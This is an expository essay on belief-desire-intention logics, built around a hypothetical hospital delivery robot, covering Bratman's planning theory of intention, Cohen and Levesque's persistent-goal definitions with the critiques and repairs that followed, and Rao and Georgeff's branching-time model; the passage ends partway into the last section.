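# Intention, belief-desire-intention logics and the formal modelling of proactive machine agents

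## Intention, proactive agents and the logical tools

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics are formal languages for describing what an agent believes, what it wants and what it has settled on doing. They originated in the 1980s, when philosophers of action and AI researchers were asking what an agent needs to pursue a goal over hours or days while the world changes. In such a logic, one can state that an agent intends an outcome, that it believes the outcome is possible and that a rule forbids one way of reaching it, then work out what follows from these statements together. Researchers use the logics to analyse intention itself, to specify software agents, and to check programs and robots against a specification.

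The agents of interest are proactive, meaning that they start action towards their goals instead of only responding to events as a smoke alarm does. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) list four properties that make a computer system an agent: autonomy (it runs without direct intervention by people and has some control over its actions and internal state), social ability (it exchanges messages with other agents and perhaps with people), reactivity (it perceives its surroundings and responds in good time to changes in them) and pro-activeness (it takes the initiative in pursuing goals). Their example of pro-activeness is an office assistant program that is told a conference has accepted its user's paper and starts looking into travel without being asked.

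Words like "believes" and "intends" need care when applied to machines. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham, whom Wooldridge and Jennings quote, observed that one can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. Few people do, because the wiring gives a simpler explanation. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that mental terms are useful when they give the simplest consistent description of a system, as they may for software too complicated to explain instruction by instruction. "The robot believes the corridor is clear" can then refer to an entry in a database or a pattern in the robot's behaviour, and the logics do not specify which.

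The same survey divides the attitudes into information attitudes, such as belief and knowledge, and pro-attitudes, which guide action and include desire, intention, obligation, commitment and choice. It suggests that an agent needs at least one of each. Belief and desire would meet that minimum, so adding intention needs a separate justification.

### The case for intentions

A hypothetical hospital robot can serve as a single case for comparing different logics. At nine in the morning it forms the intention to deliver medicine to a patient by noon. It foresees that its noise will wake other patients along the way. The shortest route runs through an isolation ward, which hospital rules forbid it to enter.

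Suppose first that the robot has only beliefs and desires, and at every moment picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, allow that this may be a plausible model of an agent with unlimited computing power. A real agent takes time to calculate, and the longer it takes, the greater the chance that changes in the world will invalidate its assumptions. The AI planning programs of the day had a related weakness, because they typically worked out a whole plan in advance and assumed that the starting state would not change before execution.

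The philosopher Michael Bratman built his theory of intention on this limit. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), a later statement of the theory, gives two reasons for having intentions about the future. Deliberation uses time and other resources, so it helps to settle some matters before the moment of action. Agents also need to coordinate, both with other people and with themselves at later times. A nurse who expects the medicine before noon can arrange her morning around it, and the robot can save enough battery at ten for the trip at eleven, but only if the robot has settled on the delivery and doesn't merely desire it most at the moment.

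Bratman argues that forming an intention changes how an agent later thinks and acts. An intention normally controls what the agent does when the time comes, whereas a desire is only one influence among others. Until then, the agent tends not to reconsider the intention. The agent must also work out how to achieve what it intends, and this means-end reasoning keeps its deliberation focused. Existing intentions act as a filter, because the agent rules out conflicting options without weighing their merits.

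Bratman, Israel and Pollack sketched an architecture around these roles. One component proposes means to ends already adopted, and another proposes options when the surroundings change. Each proposal goes through a compatibility filter, and those that pass go on to deliberation. If the hospital laundry asks the robot at ten to do a job that would keep it in the basement until one, the filter discards the request because the job overlaps with the delivery. Responding to a fire alarm is also incompatible with the delivery, but a second mechanism, the filter override, lists the kinds of event for which the agent should suspend an intention and reconsider. After deliberating, the agent may still keep its original plan. The design saves effort only if filtering takes much less computation than deliberating, so Bratman, Israel and Pollack accept imperfect filters, including "leaky" ones that let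 some incompatible options through and "clogged" ones that block some harmless options.

Plans in this theory are deliberately partial. A plan may leave stretches of time open. More importantly, it may fix an end and leave the means for later, as when someone decides to buy a book without deciding whether to pay by card. Detail about the far future is often wasted, since an agent with limited knowledge cannot foresee what will change. But the agent must fill the gaps in time. If at a quarter to twelve it still has no way of reaching the ward, its plan suffers from what Bratman calls means-end incoherence.

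An agent that comes to believe it cannot do what it intends is rationally obliged to reconsider. If it learns something less drastic, whether it should reconsider is an open question. Bratman imagines a person who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected. On reflection, the person might now prefer the concert. But reconsidering would mean rethinking other plans made around the theatre, and the gain from switching may not justify that. In such a case, it is reasonable to act on an intention that one would reasonably have given up after stopping to think.

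People rarely calculate whether reconsidering an intention is worthwhile, because the calculation would use up the time they were trying to save. They rely instead on habits of noticing and ignoring. Bratman therefore judges a habit by how well it satisfies rational desires in the long run, and judges a particular decision not to reconsider by whether it came from a reasonable habit. He restricts this two-level justification for human beings, who might otherwise cling to a rule for its own sake, and conjectures that an unrestricted version may be better suited to designing artificial planners.

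### The rival view

Many philosophers have thought that intention can be reduced to belief and desire. On Robert Audi's 1973 account, to intend an action is to believe that one will do it and to have a suitable desire guiding one towards it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) records the objection that the belief and the desire might be unrelated, and lists newer attempts by Michael Ridge and Neil Sinhababu. Tolvanen (2019), in *Intentions in tension*, sets a fair test for all these accounts, which is to explain human action without using the word "intention". Showing that belief and desire are involved in intending is not enough, since most opponents of reduction agree with that. Tolvanen defends Sinhababu's account against several older objections but criticises one of its conditions.

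Bratman argues the other side, partly on the grounds that intentions are subject to rules that desires are not. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that a man can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish his paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, but that it would be irrational for him to intend both. An agent may also settle on one of two equally attractive options. It then intends that option, even though its desires and its beliefs about the options favour neither.

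Bratman accepts that, under the rule of consistency, a person can do something intentionally without having intended that very thing. His example is a player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that he can hit either target but not both. Trying for both is sensible, and if he hits one he hits it intentionally, but he cannot rationally have intended to hit both. Critics would rather relax the rule, treating consistency as a demand that other considerations can outweigh. A deeper objection is to justifying the rules by their long-run benefits. If those benefits give the agent a reason for each single act, then a foolish decision can create a reason for carrying it out. If they do not, the theory seems to recommend habits that are useful in general but irrational in the particular case. Bratman's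 later work relies less on usefulness and more on self-governance, and the dispute is still open.

Logicians can formalise intention without settling whether it reduces to other attitudes, but they must choose how to represent it. They can give intention its own symbol and axioms, or they can define it in terms of belief, preference, time and action, in which case every law about intention must follow from laws about those. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, find it surprising that the first influential formalisation of Bratman's theory took the second approach, since Bratman insisted that intention is irreducible.

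### What a logic of intention has to deliver

Bratman gave no formal semantics. What he did give can be turned into requirements against which a logic can be tried.

1. Consistency with belief. An agent's intentions must be jointly achievable in a world where its beliefs are true. A formal constraint that ties goals and intentions to what the agent believes true or possible is a realism condition. How strong it should be is a matter of dispute: a forgetful person can apparently intend to post the bills on the way to work without believing that he will.

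2. Persistence. An intention stays in place from one moment to the next unless something removes it. At ten o'clock the robot should not need a fresh argument for the delivery it settled on at nine.

3. Grounds for dropping. Meyer and colleagues give three: the agent has achieved the thing, it believes the thing impossible, or it has abandoned a further intention that this one served. If the doctor cancels the treatment, the robot's intention to fetch the medicine from the pharmacy should go too.

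4. No automatic intending of side effects. The robot intends the delivery and foresees the noise, and it should not follow that it intends to wake anybody. The difference shows in conduct. A robot that intended to wake the patients would look for means of doing so, and would have failed at something if they slept on.

5. Refinement of plans. Intending an end should lead in time to intending sufficient means, and a more specific plan should replace a vaguer one without counting as a change of mind.

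The three grounds for dropping an intention are narrower than Bratman's account, in which more expensive theatre tickets can be a legitimate reason to reconsider. In an example from the chapter by Meyer and colleagues, a man who intends to visit Paris in spring will persist unless he learns that the trip is impossible, say because his wife prefers Spain or because a conference invitation has changed his mind. Neither of these reasons makes the trip impossible. An agent limited to the three grounds is more stubborn than Bratman's, and the designer of a robot with an override for fire alarms needs to add a fourth.

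### Worlds and accessibility

Ordinary predicate logic is poorly suited to expressing beliefs and intentions. Wooldridge and Jennings give the example of Janine, who believes that Cronos is the father of Zeus. "Zeus" and "Jupiter" name the same god, and ordinary logic always allows one name for a thing to be replaced with another. Janine would therefore have to believe that Cronos is the father of Jupiter, though she may never have heard that name. The belief also can't be written grammatically in this logic, because what she believes is a whole sentence, and a predicate takes only terms, such as names, as its arguments.

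The usual remedy is to add operators and interpret them with possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be. For each world, an accessibility relation picks out the worlds compatible with what the agent believes there. The formula Bφ, read as "the agent believes φ", is true at a world if φ is true at every world accessible from it.

| World | Medicine in the drawer? | Corridor clear? | Worlds compatible with the robot's beliefs |
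|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | w1, w2 |
| w2 | yes | no | w1, w2 |
| w3 | no | yes | w1, w2 |

Let w3 be the actual world, where somebody has emptied the drawer without the robot detecting it. The medicine is in the drawer at both w1 and w2, so the robot wrongly believes that it is carrying the medicine. The corridor is clear at one of these two worlds and blocked at the other, so the robot believes neither that the corridor is clear nor that it is blocked.

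Different attitudes call for different conditions on the relation, and each condition makes an axiom true. All the operators below share one principle, the K of the names KD45 and KD: an agent that believes φ → ψ and believes φ also believes ψ, and likewise for the others. (The K has nothing to do with the knowledge operator, which by custom has the same letter.)

| Operator | Logic | Condition on accessibility | Further axioms |
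|---|---|---|---|
| Bφ, "the agent believes φ" | KD45 | every world has at least one accessible world; the relation is transitive and Euclidean | Bφ → ¬B¬φ; Bφ → BBφ; ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ |
| Kφ, "the agent knows φ" | S5 | the worlds fall into groups that the agent cannot tell apart | Kφ → φ; Kφ → KKφ; ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ |
| Oφ, "it ought to be that φ" | KD, standard deontic logic | every world has at least one accessible world | Oφ → ¬O¬φ |

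"Euclidean" means that if two worlds are both accessible from a third, each is accessible from the other. Under the belief axioms, the agent does not believe contradictory things and has correct beliefs about what it does and does not believe. The table of three worlds meets all the KD45 conditions.

Knowledge, unlike belief, must be true. If the robot's sensors cannot tell w1, w2 and w3 apart, all three form one group in S5. The drawer is empty in one of them, so the robot does not know that the drawer holds the medicine, even at w1, where its belief is correct. By the last S5 axiom, the robot knows that it does not know this, yet oddly it still believes that the drawer is full. Many philosophers reject the axiom for human knowledge, but computer scientists often keep it because it fits the question of which situations a machine's state can distinguish.

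The shared principle is a larger idealisation. Together with the rule that agents believe every logical truth, it implies that they believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, however long the proof. Bratman introduced intentions because agents cannot think everything through, but the standard semantics of belief describes agents that have already done so.

### Obligation

The accessible worlds for the operator O are the ideal ones, in which everyone keeps the rules. The ban on entering the isolation ward is written O¬enter, which means that the robot stays out in every ideal world. The logic omits the axiom Oφ → φ because agents sometimes break rules, so it can describe a robot that has entered the ward despite the ban.

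The axiom Oφ → ¬O¬φ forbids conflicts of obligation. Suppose the hospital also obliges the robot to deliver by noon, and a flood closes every route except the one through the ward. If the model keeps only the worlds that are still possible after the flood, delivery implies entry in all of them. From O(deliver) and O(deliver → enter), the shared principle gives O(enter). The axiom then gives ¬O¬enter, which contradicts the ban on entering the ward. No remaining world satisfies both duties, but the condition on accessibility requires at least one ideal world. Standard deontic logic therefore cannot describe this hospital until someone withdraws one of the duties. A nurse would more likely say that both duties still hold and that the robot cannot fulfil them both.

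### Time

Intentions concern the future, so the logic needs operators for time. In linear time, each moment has one successor. Fφ means that φ will hold at some point, Gφ means that φ will hold from now on, and φ U ψ means that ψ will come true and φ holds until it does. F sets no deadline, so a robot that delivers next week satisfies F(deliver). A deadline such as "by noon" needs something like ¬noon U deliver, which means that the delivery will happen and noon will not pass before it does.

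In branching time, a moment may have several successors, so the possible futures form a tree. Two further operators, A and E, mean "on every path" and "on some path". Suppose the robot is at a junction at eleven o'clock. It would arrive at half past eleven if it went through the isolation ward. If it took the corridor, it would arrive at ten to twelve if the lift worked and at twenty past twelve if not. If "ontime" stands for a delivery made before noon, AF(ontime) is false because the lift may fail. E(F ontime ∧ G¬enter) is true because the robot can take the corridor and, if the lift works, deliver in time without ever breaking the rule.

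A linear logic represents the three courses of events as three separate lines, and if the robot cannot tell which line it is on, all three are accessible for its beliefs. This works well for describing what the robot expects, but less well for describing what it could do but will not, because a single line contains only what happens. Meyer and colleagues express the same difference with two operators for action. One means that an action can be carried out with φ as a result, and the other means that the action is about to happen and φ will hold afterwards.

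### Intention as one more operator

If intention is treated in the same way, the logic can imply that an agent intends side effects it merely expects. On this treatment, Iφ is true if φ holds in every world where the agent's intentions come out as planned. The requirement of consistency suggests a simple realism condition, that all these worlds are among those the agent believes possible. The robot believes that delivering means waking patients, B(deliver → wake). Since every intention world is a belief world, I(deliver → wake) follows. The robot also intends to deliver, so by the shared principle it intends to wake the patients, I(wake).

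This is the side-effect problem, which Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) also call the package deal problem. The stock example is a person who intends to go to the dentist and believes that it will hurt, but does not intend the pain. Requiring only that some intention world be a belief world would block the step from belief to intention, but not consequences that hold by logic alone. A robot that intends to deliver the medicine would still intend that it either delivers the medicine or floods the ward. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, kept the stronger condition for the agent's preferences and tried to solve the problem by defining intention as a kind of persistent goal.

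## Cohen and Levesque: intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque define intention step by step in terms of events, time, belief and goals. At about the same time, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff gave intention its own operator instead. Creel (2005) restates Cohen and Levesque's definitions in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a master's thesis that sets out to repair their theory. Creel treats the theory as a specification for people who design agents, so the hospital robot can satisfy it without reasoning in this logic.

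### Events, belief and choice

Time is linear in this logic. A possible world is one complete history, a sequence of numbered moments with a primitive event leading from each to the next. Every primitive event has a single agent. HAPPENS(a) means the event or sequence of events a comes next, and DONE(a) means a has just finished. Inside the brackets, "a; b" means a followed immediately by b, and "p?" is a test, which takes no time and succeeds if p is true.

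HAPPENS(a; p?) therefore means that a comes next and p is true when a ends, but a need not cause p. If the robot hums for a minute while an engineer finishes repairing the lift, HAPPENS(hum; lift works?) is true. Creel acknowledges that the semantics contains no causal links between actions and facts.

The rest of this section relies mainly on two abbreviations. LATER p, defined as ¬p ∧ Fp, means that p is false now but will be true at some point. BEFORE(p, q) means that if q ever comes true, p comes true at or before that point.

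The belief operator BEL obeys the KD45 axioms. GOAL obeys KD and a strong realism condition, which requires every world compatible with the agent's goals to be compatible with its beliefs. At nine o'clock the robot considers possible some histories in which the lift works and others in which it fails. Its goal worlds are the histories among these in which the medicine arrives before noon.

The realism condition makes BEL p → GOAL p valid. If the robot believes that there will be a fire drill at ten, the drill takes place in all its belief worlds and hence in all its goal worlds, so the drill counts as a "goal". The GOAL operator covers everything true in all the robot's goal worlds, whether or not the robot wants it. Meyer and colleagues call the operator "realistic preference" instead.

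### From goal to intention

Let p be "the patient received the medicine before noon". The first definition is of an achievement goal:

A-GOAL p = GOAL(LATER p) ∧ BEL ¬p

The robot has chosen that p will come true later, and believes that p is false now. A persistent goal adds a condition on giving up:

P-GOAL p = A-GOAL p ∧ BEFORE(BEL p ∨ BEL G¬p, ¬GOAL(LATER p))

The robot cannot stop choosing p until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true. If noon passes without a delivery, a robot with a working clock can tell that p will never be true, so it may stop. Believing that p *will* come true does not allow the robot to stop, so the theory avoids the Little Nell problem, in which a rescuer drops his intention because he is confident of succeeding.

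The BEFORE clause concerns the rest of the history, so whether the robot has a persistent goal at nine depends partly on what it does at eleven. As Creel points out, an agent can therefore be wrong about its own commitments. An engineer also could not confirm that the robot has a persistent goal by inspecting its memory at nine.

Intention comes in two forms. The first is towards an action:

INTEND₁ a = P-GOAL DONE((BEL HAPPENS(a))?; a)

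The robot has the persistent goal of having done a immediately after believing that it was about to do a. If its brakes fail and it rolls down the ramp that it meant to drive down later, it has not done what it intended. The second form is towards a state of affairs:

INTEND₂ p = P-GOAL ∃e DONE([BEL ∃e′ HAPPENS(e′; p?) ∧ ¬GOAL ¬HAPPENS(e; p?)]?; e; p?)

Here e and e′ are sequences of the robot's own events. The robot has the persistent goal of having done some e that ended with p true. Just before e, it must have believed that some sequence e′ it was about to perform would lead to p, and it must not have ruled out that e would be that sequence. Because e and e′ may differ, the robot can set out without having settled every turn of the route.

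The fire drill shows why the last step is needed. If the robot expects the drill until it happens, the drill meets the definition of a persistent goal, but it is not an intention because somebody else runs it. The longer formula also handles a case that Cohen and Levesque take from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man intends to kill his uncle, becomes so agitated while driving to do it that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The man never thought that this event would kill his uncle, so his intention remains unfulfilled even though his uncle is dead.

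Meyer and colleagues give a shorter chain in their handbook chapter, and the two are easy to confuse.

| Step | Handbook version | Difference from the 1990 version |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement goal | PREF Fp ∧ BEL ¬p | None in effect, given realism |
| Persistent goal | A-GOAL p ∧ (A-GOAL p U (BEL p ∨ BEL G¬p)) | The agent must eventually believe p true or impossible; in 1990 a separate assumption stops it from holding a goal for ever |
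| Intention | P-GOAL p ∧ BEL F ∃a HAPPENS(a; p?) | The agent's own action is something it expects, not part of what it is committed to |

Suppose a nurse delivers the medicine at eleven. In the handbook version, the robot drops its intention as achieved. In the 1990 version, the robot's goal was to be the one who delivered the medicine. The nurse has made that impossible, since the patient needs only one dose, so the robot drops its intention as impossible. The handbook version also counts the uncle's death as success, because it requires only that the man expected to kill him.

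### When the reason has gone

Both versions so far leave out the third ground for dropping an intention, which Cohen and Levesque add later in their paper. In the handbook notation, the persistent goal then lasts until BEL p ∨ BEL G¬p ∨ ψ holds, where ψ is some further condition. Meyer and colleagues illustrate it with a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb the wall. When another student opens the door, the first drops the plan, though he has not climbed the wall and still could. For the robot, ψ might be "the doctor has cancelled the treatment". Without this clause, a robot that heard of the cancellation at ten would have to carry on, because the medicine could still arrive by noon. Meyer and colleagues leave ψ out of their main definition because an unspecified condition makes general results hard to prove.

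Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, argues that even three conditions for dropping an intention are too few. Joe intends to go to Mars so that history books will mention him, then realises that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. He hasn't been to Mars, he doesn't think the trip is impossible, and he would still like to be in the history books, so none of the three conditions applies and he has to persist. One could also let agents drop intentions that have become too burdensome. Singh replies that the rule would then be to keep an intention for as long as it is useful, and an agent that checks this at every moment has no need of intentions.

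Singh's own proposal gives each intention a level of commitment, ideally equal to the utility the agent expects from it. The agent reconsiders only after its effort has gone well above that level, or after it has tried all the low-effort and safe means it knows. If the robot had committed forty minutes of effort to the delivery, a ten-minute delay would not make it reconsider.

Joe's case is a good objection to the definition as written, but whether the definition is empty depends on how the agent tests ψ. A short list of triggers, like the filter override for fire alarms, takes little computation to check and leaves most intentions unchanged most of the time. But the theory lacks guidance on which triggers belong on the list.

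### Side effects

The dentist's patient expects pain. Under strong realism, the pain occurs in all her goal worlds, so she has the goal of being in pain. Cohen and Levesque accept this, but argue that she need not be committed to that goal.

The robot likewise has the achievement goal of waking the patients along its route. At half past ten it learns that the nurses have moved them to another floor, and it stops choosing to wake them. The goal did not persist in the required sense, because the robot dropped it without believing that it had woken the patients or that it never could. The news does not affect its goal of making the delivery. An effect that is already present cannot even be an achievement goal. A patient who arrives in pain cannot have the goal that she *will* be in pain, because LATER requires that she is not in pain yet.

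Creel tabulates inferences that fail for persistent goals. A persistent goal that p does not imply a persistent goal that q when p → q is true, when the agent believes it, when the agent believes that it always holds, or even when the agent always believes that it always holds. A persistent goal that p and q also does not imply a persistent goal that q. A robot may be committed to the patient's having both medicine and a blanket without being committed to the patient's having a blanket, because the blanket is already there.

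Waking the patients still meets every clause of the definition of a persistent goal if the robot never stops believing that delivering means waking them, always has a definite belief about whether it has woken them yet, and succeeds in delivering. While the robot chooses to deliver, it also chooses to wake the patients until it believes that it has done so. It stops choosing to deliver because it believes it has delivered, and it then also believes that it has woken them. It therefore never gives up waking them before believing that it has succeeded.

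The general implication fails only because other histories are possible, such as one in which the robot finds the delivery impossible and loses interest in the noise. The problem remains in a history where nothing like that happens. It is worse for logical consequences, because an agent in this logic cannot stop believing a logical truth. For example, under the same conditions, a robot that succeeds in delivering the medicine had the persistent goal of delivering it or flooding the ward.

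But if patients slept through its visit, the robot would not try again to wake them. A definition based on a single line of events can miss this, because it concerns what the robot would do in a different situation. In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, the 2007 paper that grew out of the thesis, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger keep the persistent goal but admit that it excludes side effects "for the wrong reasons".

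Other researchers changed the semantics. According to Meyer and colleagues, Sadek argued for a weaker realism in which goal worlds and belief worlds only have to overlap. An agent then cannot believe p and prefer ¬p, but it no longer has to prefer everything it believes. The fire drill is no longer a goal, and some of the robot's goal worlds can contain a silent delivery that it thinks impossible. The agent still has to prefer the logical consequences of what it prefers. Su and colleagues blocked side effects by replacing the accessibility relation for preference with a more flexible structure. A drawback is that an agent can prefer "medicine and blanket" without preferring either one.

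In *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, Konolige and Pollack (1993) reject normal modal logics for intention. In these logics, an operator is true when its formula holds at every accessible world. Konolige and Pollack instead represent the intending agent's cognitive state directly, and argue that this gives a much simpler model. If the model records which outcomes the robot has adopted, the record can include delivery without waking. The robot then intends only delivery, however long it believes that the two are linked. This handles the dentist case more cleanly than persistence does, but the semantics guarantees fewer laws. In a normal logic, one condition on the accessibility relation ensures that all of an agent's intentions are consistent together, whereas a record of adopted outcomes could contain two that conflict unless the designer adds a rule against it.

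### Goals that come true on their own

In 1992 Singh published a critique of the theory with three further objections, which Creel quotes at length. The first concerns a theorem linking commitment to success:

P-GOAL p ∧ G(COMPETENT p) ∧ ¬BEFORE(BEL G¬p, ¬GOAL(LATER p)) → Fp

COMPETENT p means that if the agent believes p, then p is true. The third condition is that, before dropping the goal, the agent does not conclude that p will never happen. If all three conditions hold, p comes true. The proof assumes "no infinite persistence", which means that every agent eventually drops each of its achievement goals. Before dropping the goal, the agent must have believed either that p was true or that p would never happen. The third condition rules out the second belief, so the agent believed p, and by competence p was true.

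Singh's example is the proposition that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. If Singh makes this his persistent goal, never believes it is true when it is false, and never concludes that it is impossible, the theorem implies that Kohl will reach the summit, though neither man has tried to get him there. Similarly, if a robot in the hospital sits in its charging bay with the persistent goal that somebody will repair the lift, the theorem implies that somebody will, as long as the robot never concludes that this is impossible and never believes the lift has been repaired when it is still broken.

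The assumption that agents do not keep goals for ever causes the problem. Combined with the definition of a persistent goal, it excludes from the model every history in which the lift stays broken and the robot never gives up its goal. Singh also notes that the assumption does not prevent endless procrastination, and that the theory has no principle of fairness, under which an agent that tries often enough eventually succeeds.

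Creel and colleagues answer with two grades of intention:

WEAK-INTEND₂ p = P-GOAL ∃a DONE(a; p?)

INTEND₂′ p = WEAK-INTEND₂ p ∧ ∃e BEL HAPPENS(e; p?)

An agent weakly intends p if it is committed to bringing p about itself, with or without a plan. It strongly intends p if it also believes that it is about to do something that will end with p true. A new assumption, "no infinite deferral", connects commitment to action by requiring that an agent with a persistent goal that p will at some point strongly intend p, unless it concludes that p is impossible before giving up. Success then depends on whether the agent is right about its plan.

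This is the right approach, but the details need care. Adding an assumption never removes a theorem, so the repair works only if the old assumption is dropped. Creel drops it explicitly in the thesis, but the 2007 paper is less clear. The paper also applies the new assumption to every persistent goal, so if Singh never gives up hope of Kohl reaching the summit of Everest, he must come to believe that some act of his own is about to put Kohl there. The thesis version is better because it covers only what an agent has committed itself to doing. Neither version requires the agent's act to cause the result, so if Kohl reaches the summit just as Singh finishes a cup of tea, Singh still counts as having "done" something that ended with Kohl on the summit.

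### The same action twice

If the robot presses the lift button and nothing happens, it may want to press again, but under the 1990 definition it cannot intend to. An intention to press is a persistent goal of having pressed, and an agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal's content is false. The robot knows that it has just pressed the button on purpose, so it doesn't meet this condition. Singh uses the same point against Cohen and Levesque's claim that an agent who intends to do a and then b also intends to do a. If the agent has just done a, it may intend the sequence without being able to intend a.

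The repair adds an expected outcome to the action:

WEAK-INTEND₁ a = ∃s P-GOAL DONE(a; s¿)

The language cannot quantify over formulas, so s stands for the set of histories in which the outcome obtains, and "s¿" tests for that outcome. Creel and colleagues give the example of a lumberjack who wants a deeper cut from each stroke of the axe. Someone who rings an alarm twice wants to warn the people within earshot at the second ring. On this account, the robot intends the second press to be the one that brings the lift.

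This repair fails if the published semantics is taken literally. The test s¿ succeeds in a history if and only if the history belongs to the set, regardless of the moment. The robot has just pressed the button in every history that it believes possible. To have the new goal, it must believe that it has *not* just pressed with outcome s, so none of these histories can belong to the set. But its goal worlds are among these histories, and in each goal world it must later press with outcome s, so each must belong to the set. This contradiction leaves the robot stuck after one press, as before. The semantics can be fixed by letting an outcome hold at some moments of a history and fail at others.

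With that correction, the proposal works for agents that act for a reason they can state. Creel concedes that a purely reactive machine might repeatedly aim at the same result, but replies that nobody needs a logic of intention to specify one.

### Two errands at once

Singh's third case is a cafeteria worker with one order for tea and one for coffee. Both jobs begin with picking up a cup. The worker picks one up before deciding what to pour, because the choice depends on which pot is ready and whether somebody is in the way. He then pours coffee and takes it to the table. The 1990 definition of intending an action requires him to have believed, before the first step, that he was about to do the whole sequence. He didn't believe this, so under the definition he has served the coffee without fulfilling his intention to serve it.

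Singh concludes that the theory does not allow agents to hold several intentions in this natural way. Creel replies that the worker can still have both intentions, since he might later serve coffee after believing from the start that he would. That is correct, but it means the worker would be committed to serving the coffee again, this time with that belief.

The repair is to distinguish weak from strong intention. The worker weakly intends to serve both drinks and forms a strong intention once he has chosen a pot. The robot can do the same with medicine for one ward and linen for another, when both errands begin with a trip to the lift. This fits well with Bratman's partial plans and is the most convincing of the three repairs. But a sequence "a; b; c" allows no other actions between its steps, so if the robot alternates between the errands, it completes neither as a sequence. It has to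 intend the results, such as the linen being on the ward, and leave the actions open.

The repair has other problems. The weak form drops the belief that excluded accidents, so the man who runs over his uncle now fulfils his weak intention, as Creel and colleagues accept. The strong form requires certainty, so if the robot thinks the lift may fail, it does not strongly intend to deliver the medicine until it is past the lift. Neither form explains how a vague intention becomes a detailed one. Meyer and colleagues single out this refinement as a central part of Bratman's theory that the original logic does not account for.

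### Finding out, and getting help

Herzig and Longin changed the achievement goal. An agent can drop a goal as achieved only when it believes it achieved, so in their view the agent should aim at having that belief. In the notation of Meyer and colleagues, their definition is:

A-GOAL p = PREF F BEL p ∧ ¬BEL p

Suppose the robot sends the medicine through a pneumatic tube and believes it will never find out whether the tube delivered it. The new definition doesn't let it have the achievement goal that the medicine arrives. The 1990 definition does, even though the robot will never be able to mark the goal as achieved. The second half of the new formula, however, is more permissive than the original. If the robot is unsure whether the night shift has already given the dose, it doesn't believe that the patient is without it, so under the 1990 definition it cannot have the achievement goal that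 the patient gets the dose. Herzig and Longin let it adopt the goal and go to check.

This is a sensible design rule for a machine, since it gives every goal a stopping point the machine can detect. It is less plausible for people. A woman who makes a will intends her niece to have the house after her death, so she does not expect to see it happen.

Sadek and Bretier looked at goals that an agent reaches through somebody else. In the handbook version, the robot must believe that an action of its own will end with the medicine delivered. Sadek and Bretier accept less:

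INTEND p = P-GOAL p ∧ PREF F ∃a HAPPENS(a; (Fp)?)

The robot only has to choose to do something after which p eventually comes true. It can hand the box to a nurse at the door of the isolation ward and still intend the delivery, so this definition suits a hospital better than the original. But the definition is also worse at distinguishing actions that cause the delivery from those that only precede it, because any earlier action now fits the formula.

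Cohen and Levesque also discussed a stronger definition, under which the agent chooses to perform every action that it believes would lead to its goal. Herzig and Longin objected that this commits agents to illegal and ruinous means. A man who intends to spend a weekend in Paris would have to steal a car if a train strike left him no other way to get there. A hospital robot that intends to reach a patient would have to drive through an isolation ward if it believed that route led to the patient, even if a rule forbade it to enter, because the definition does not take such rules into account.

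## Rao and Georgeff: intention in branching time

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, replaced Cohen and Levesque's single lines of events with trees that include what the agent could have done instead. They also treated intention as primitive instead of defining it. Belief, goal and intention each have their own operator (BEL, GOAL and INTEND), and axioms connect the three.

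In the branching logic, the hospital robot's intentions at nine depend only on which trees are accessible to it at nine, whereas a persistent goal depends partly on what the robot does later. The logic adds commitment separately, as an axiom about how intentions change over time, so a designer can replace that axiom without changing the meaning of INTEND.

### Worlds as trees

A world in this logic is a tree with one past and many possible futures. Each step in the tree is labelled with an event and whether it succeeded or failed. The agent chooses which event to attempt, and the environment determines whether the attempt succeeds. The logic records failures because they too have consequences. As Rao and Georgeff point out, a thief who tries to rob a bank and fails is in a different situation from one who never tried.

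The operators "optional" and "inevitable" are other names for E ("on some path") and A ("on every path"), and the temporal part of the language is CTL*, a standard branching-time logic for reasoning about programs. With F ("eventually"), they can express that it is optional that John will one day visit London and inevitable that the world will one day end.

BEL, GOAL and INTEND apply only to formulas that are true or false at a moment. The formula Fp, "the medicine will arrive", is true or false of a path, so the robot cannot intend Fp itself, only inevitable Fp or optional Fp. BEL φ is true at a moment if φ is true at that moment in every tree accessible for belief. GOAL and INTEND work the same way, each with its own accessible trees. Belief obeys the KD45 axioms, and goals and intentions obey KD.

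Suppose the robot is at the junction at ten o'clock. It can take the corridor now, take it at eleven after charging its battery, or go through the isolation ward. The corridor takes fifty minutes if the lift works and eighty if it doesn't, and the robot doesn't know whether the lift works. It wants to deliver by noon and stay out of the ward.

| Tree | Lift | Branches, with time of arrival |
|---|---|---|
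| Belief tree b1 | works | corridor now (10:50); corridor at eleven (11:50); ward (10:30) |
| Belief tree b2 | broken | corridor now (11:20); corridor at eleven (12:20); ward (10:30) |
| Goal tree g1 | works | corridor now (10:50); corridor at eleven (11:50) |
| Goal tree g2 | broken | corridor now (11:20) |
| Intention tree i1 | works | corridor now (10:50) |
| Intention tree i2 | broken | corridor now (11:20) |

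Two belief trees represent the robot's ignorance about the lift, and the branches within each tree represent its choices. The goal trees are belief trees without the branches the robot does not want. The intention trees keep only the branch it has settled on.

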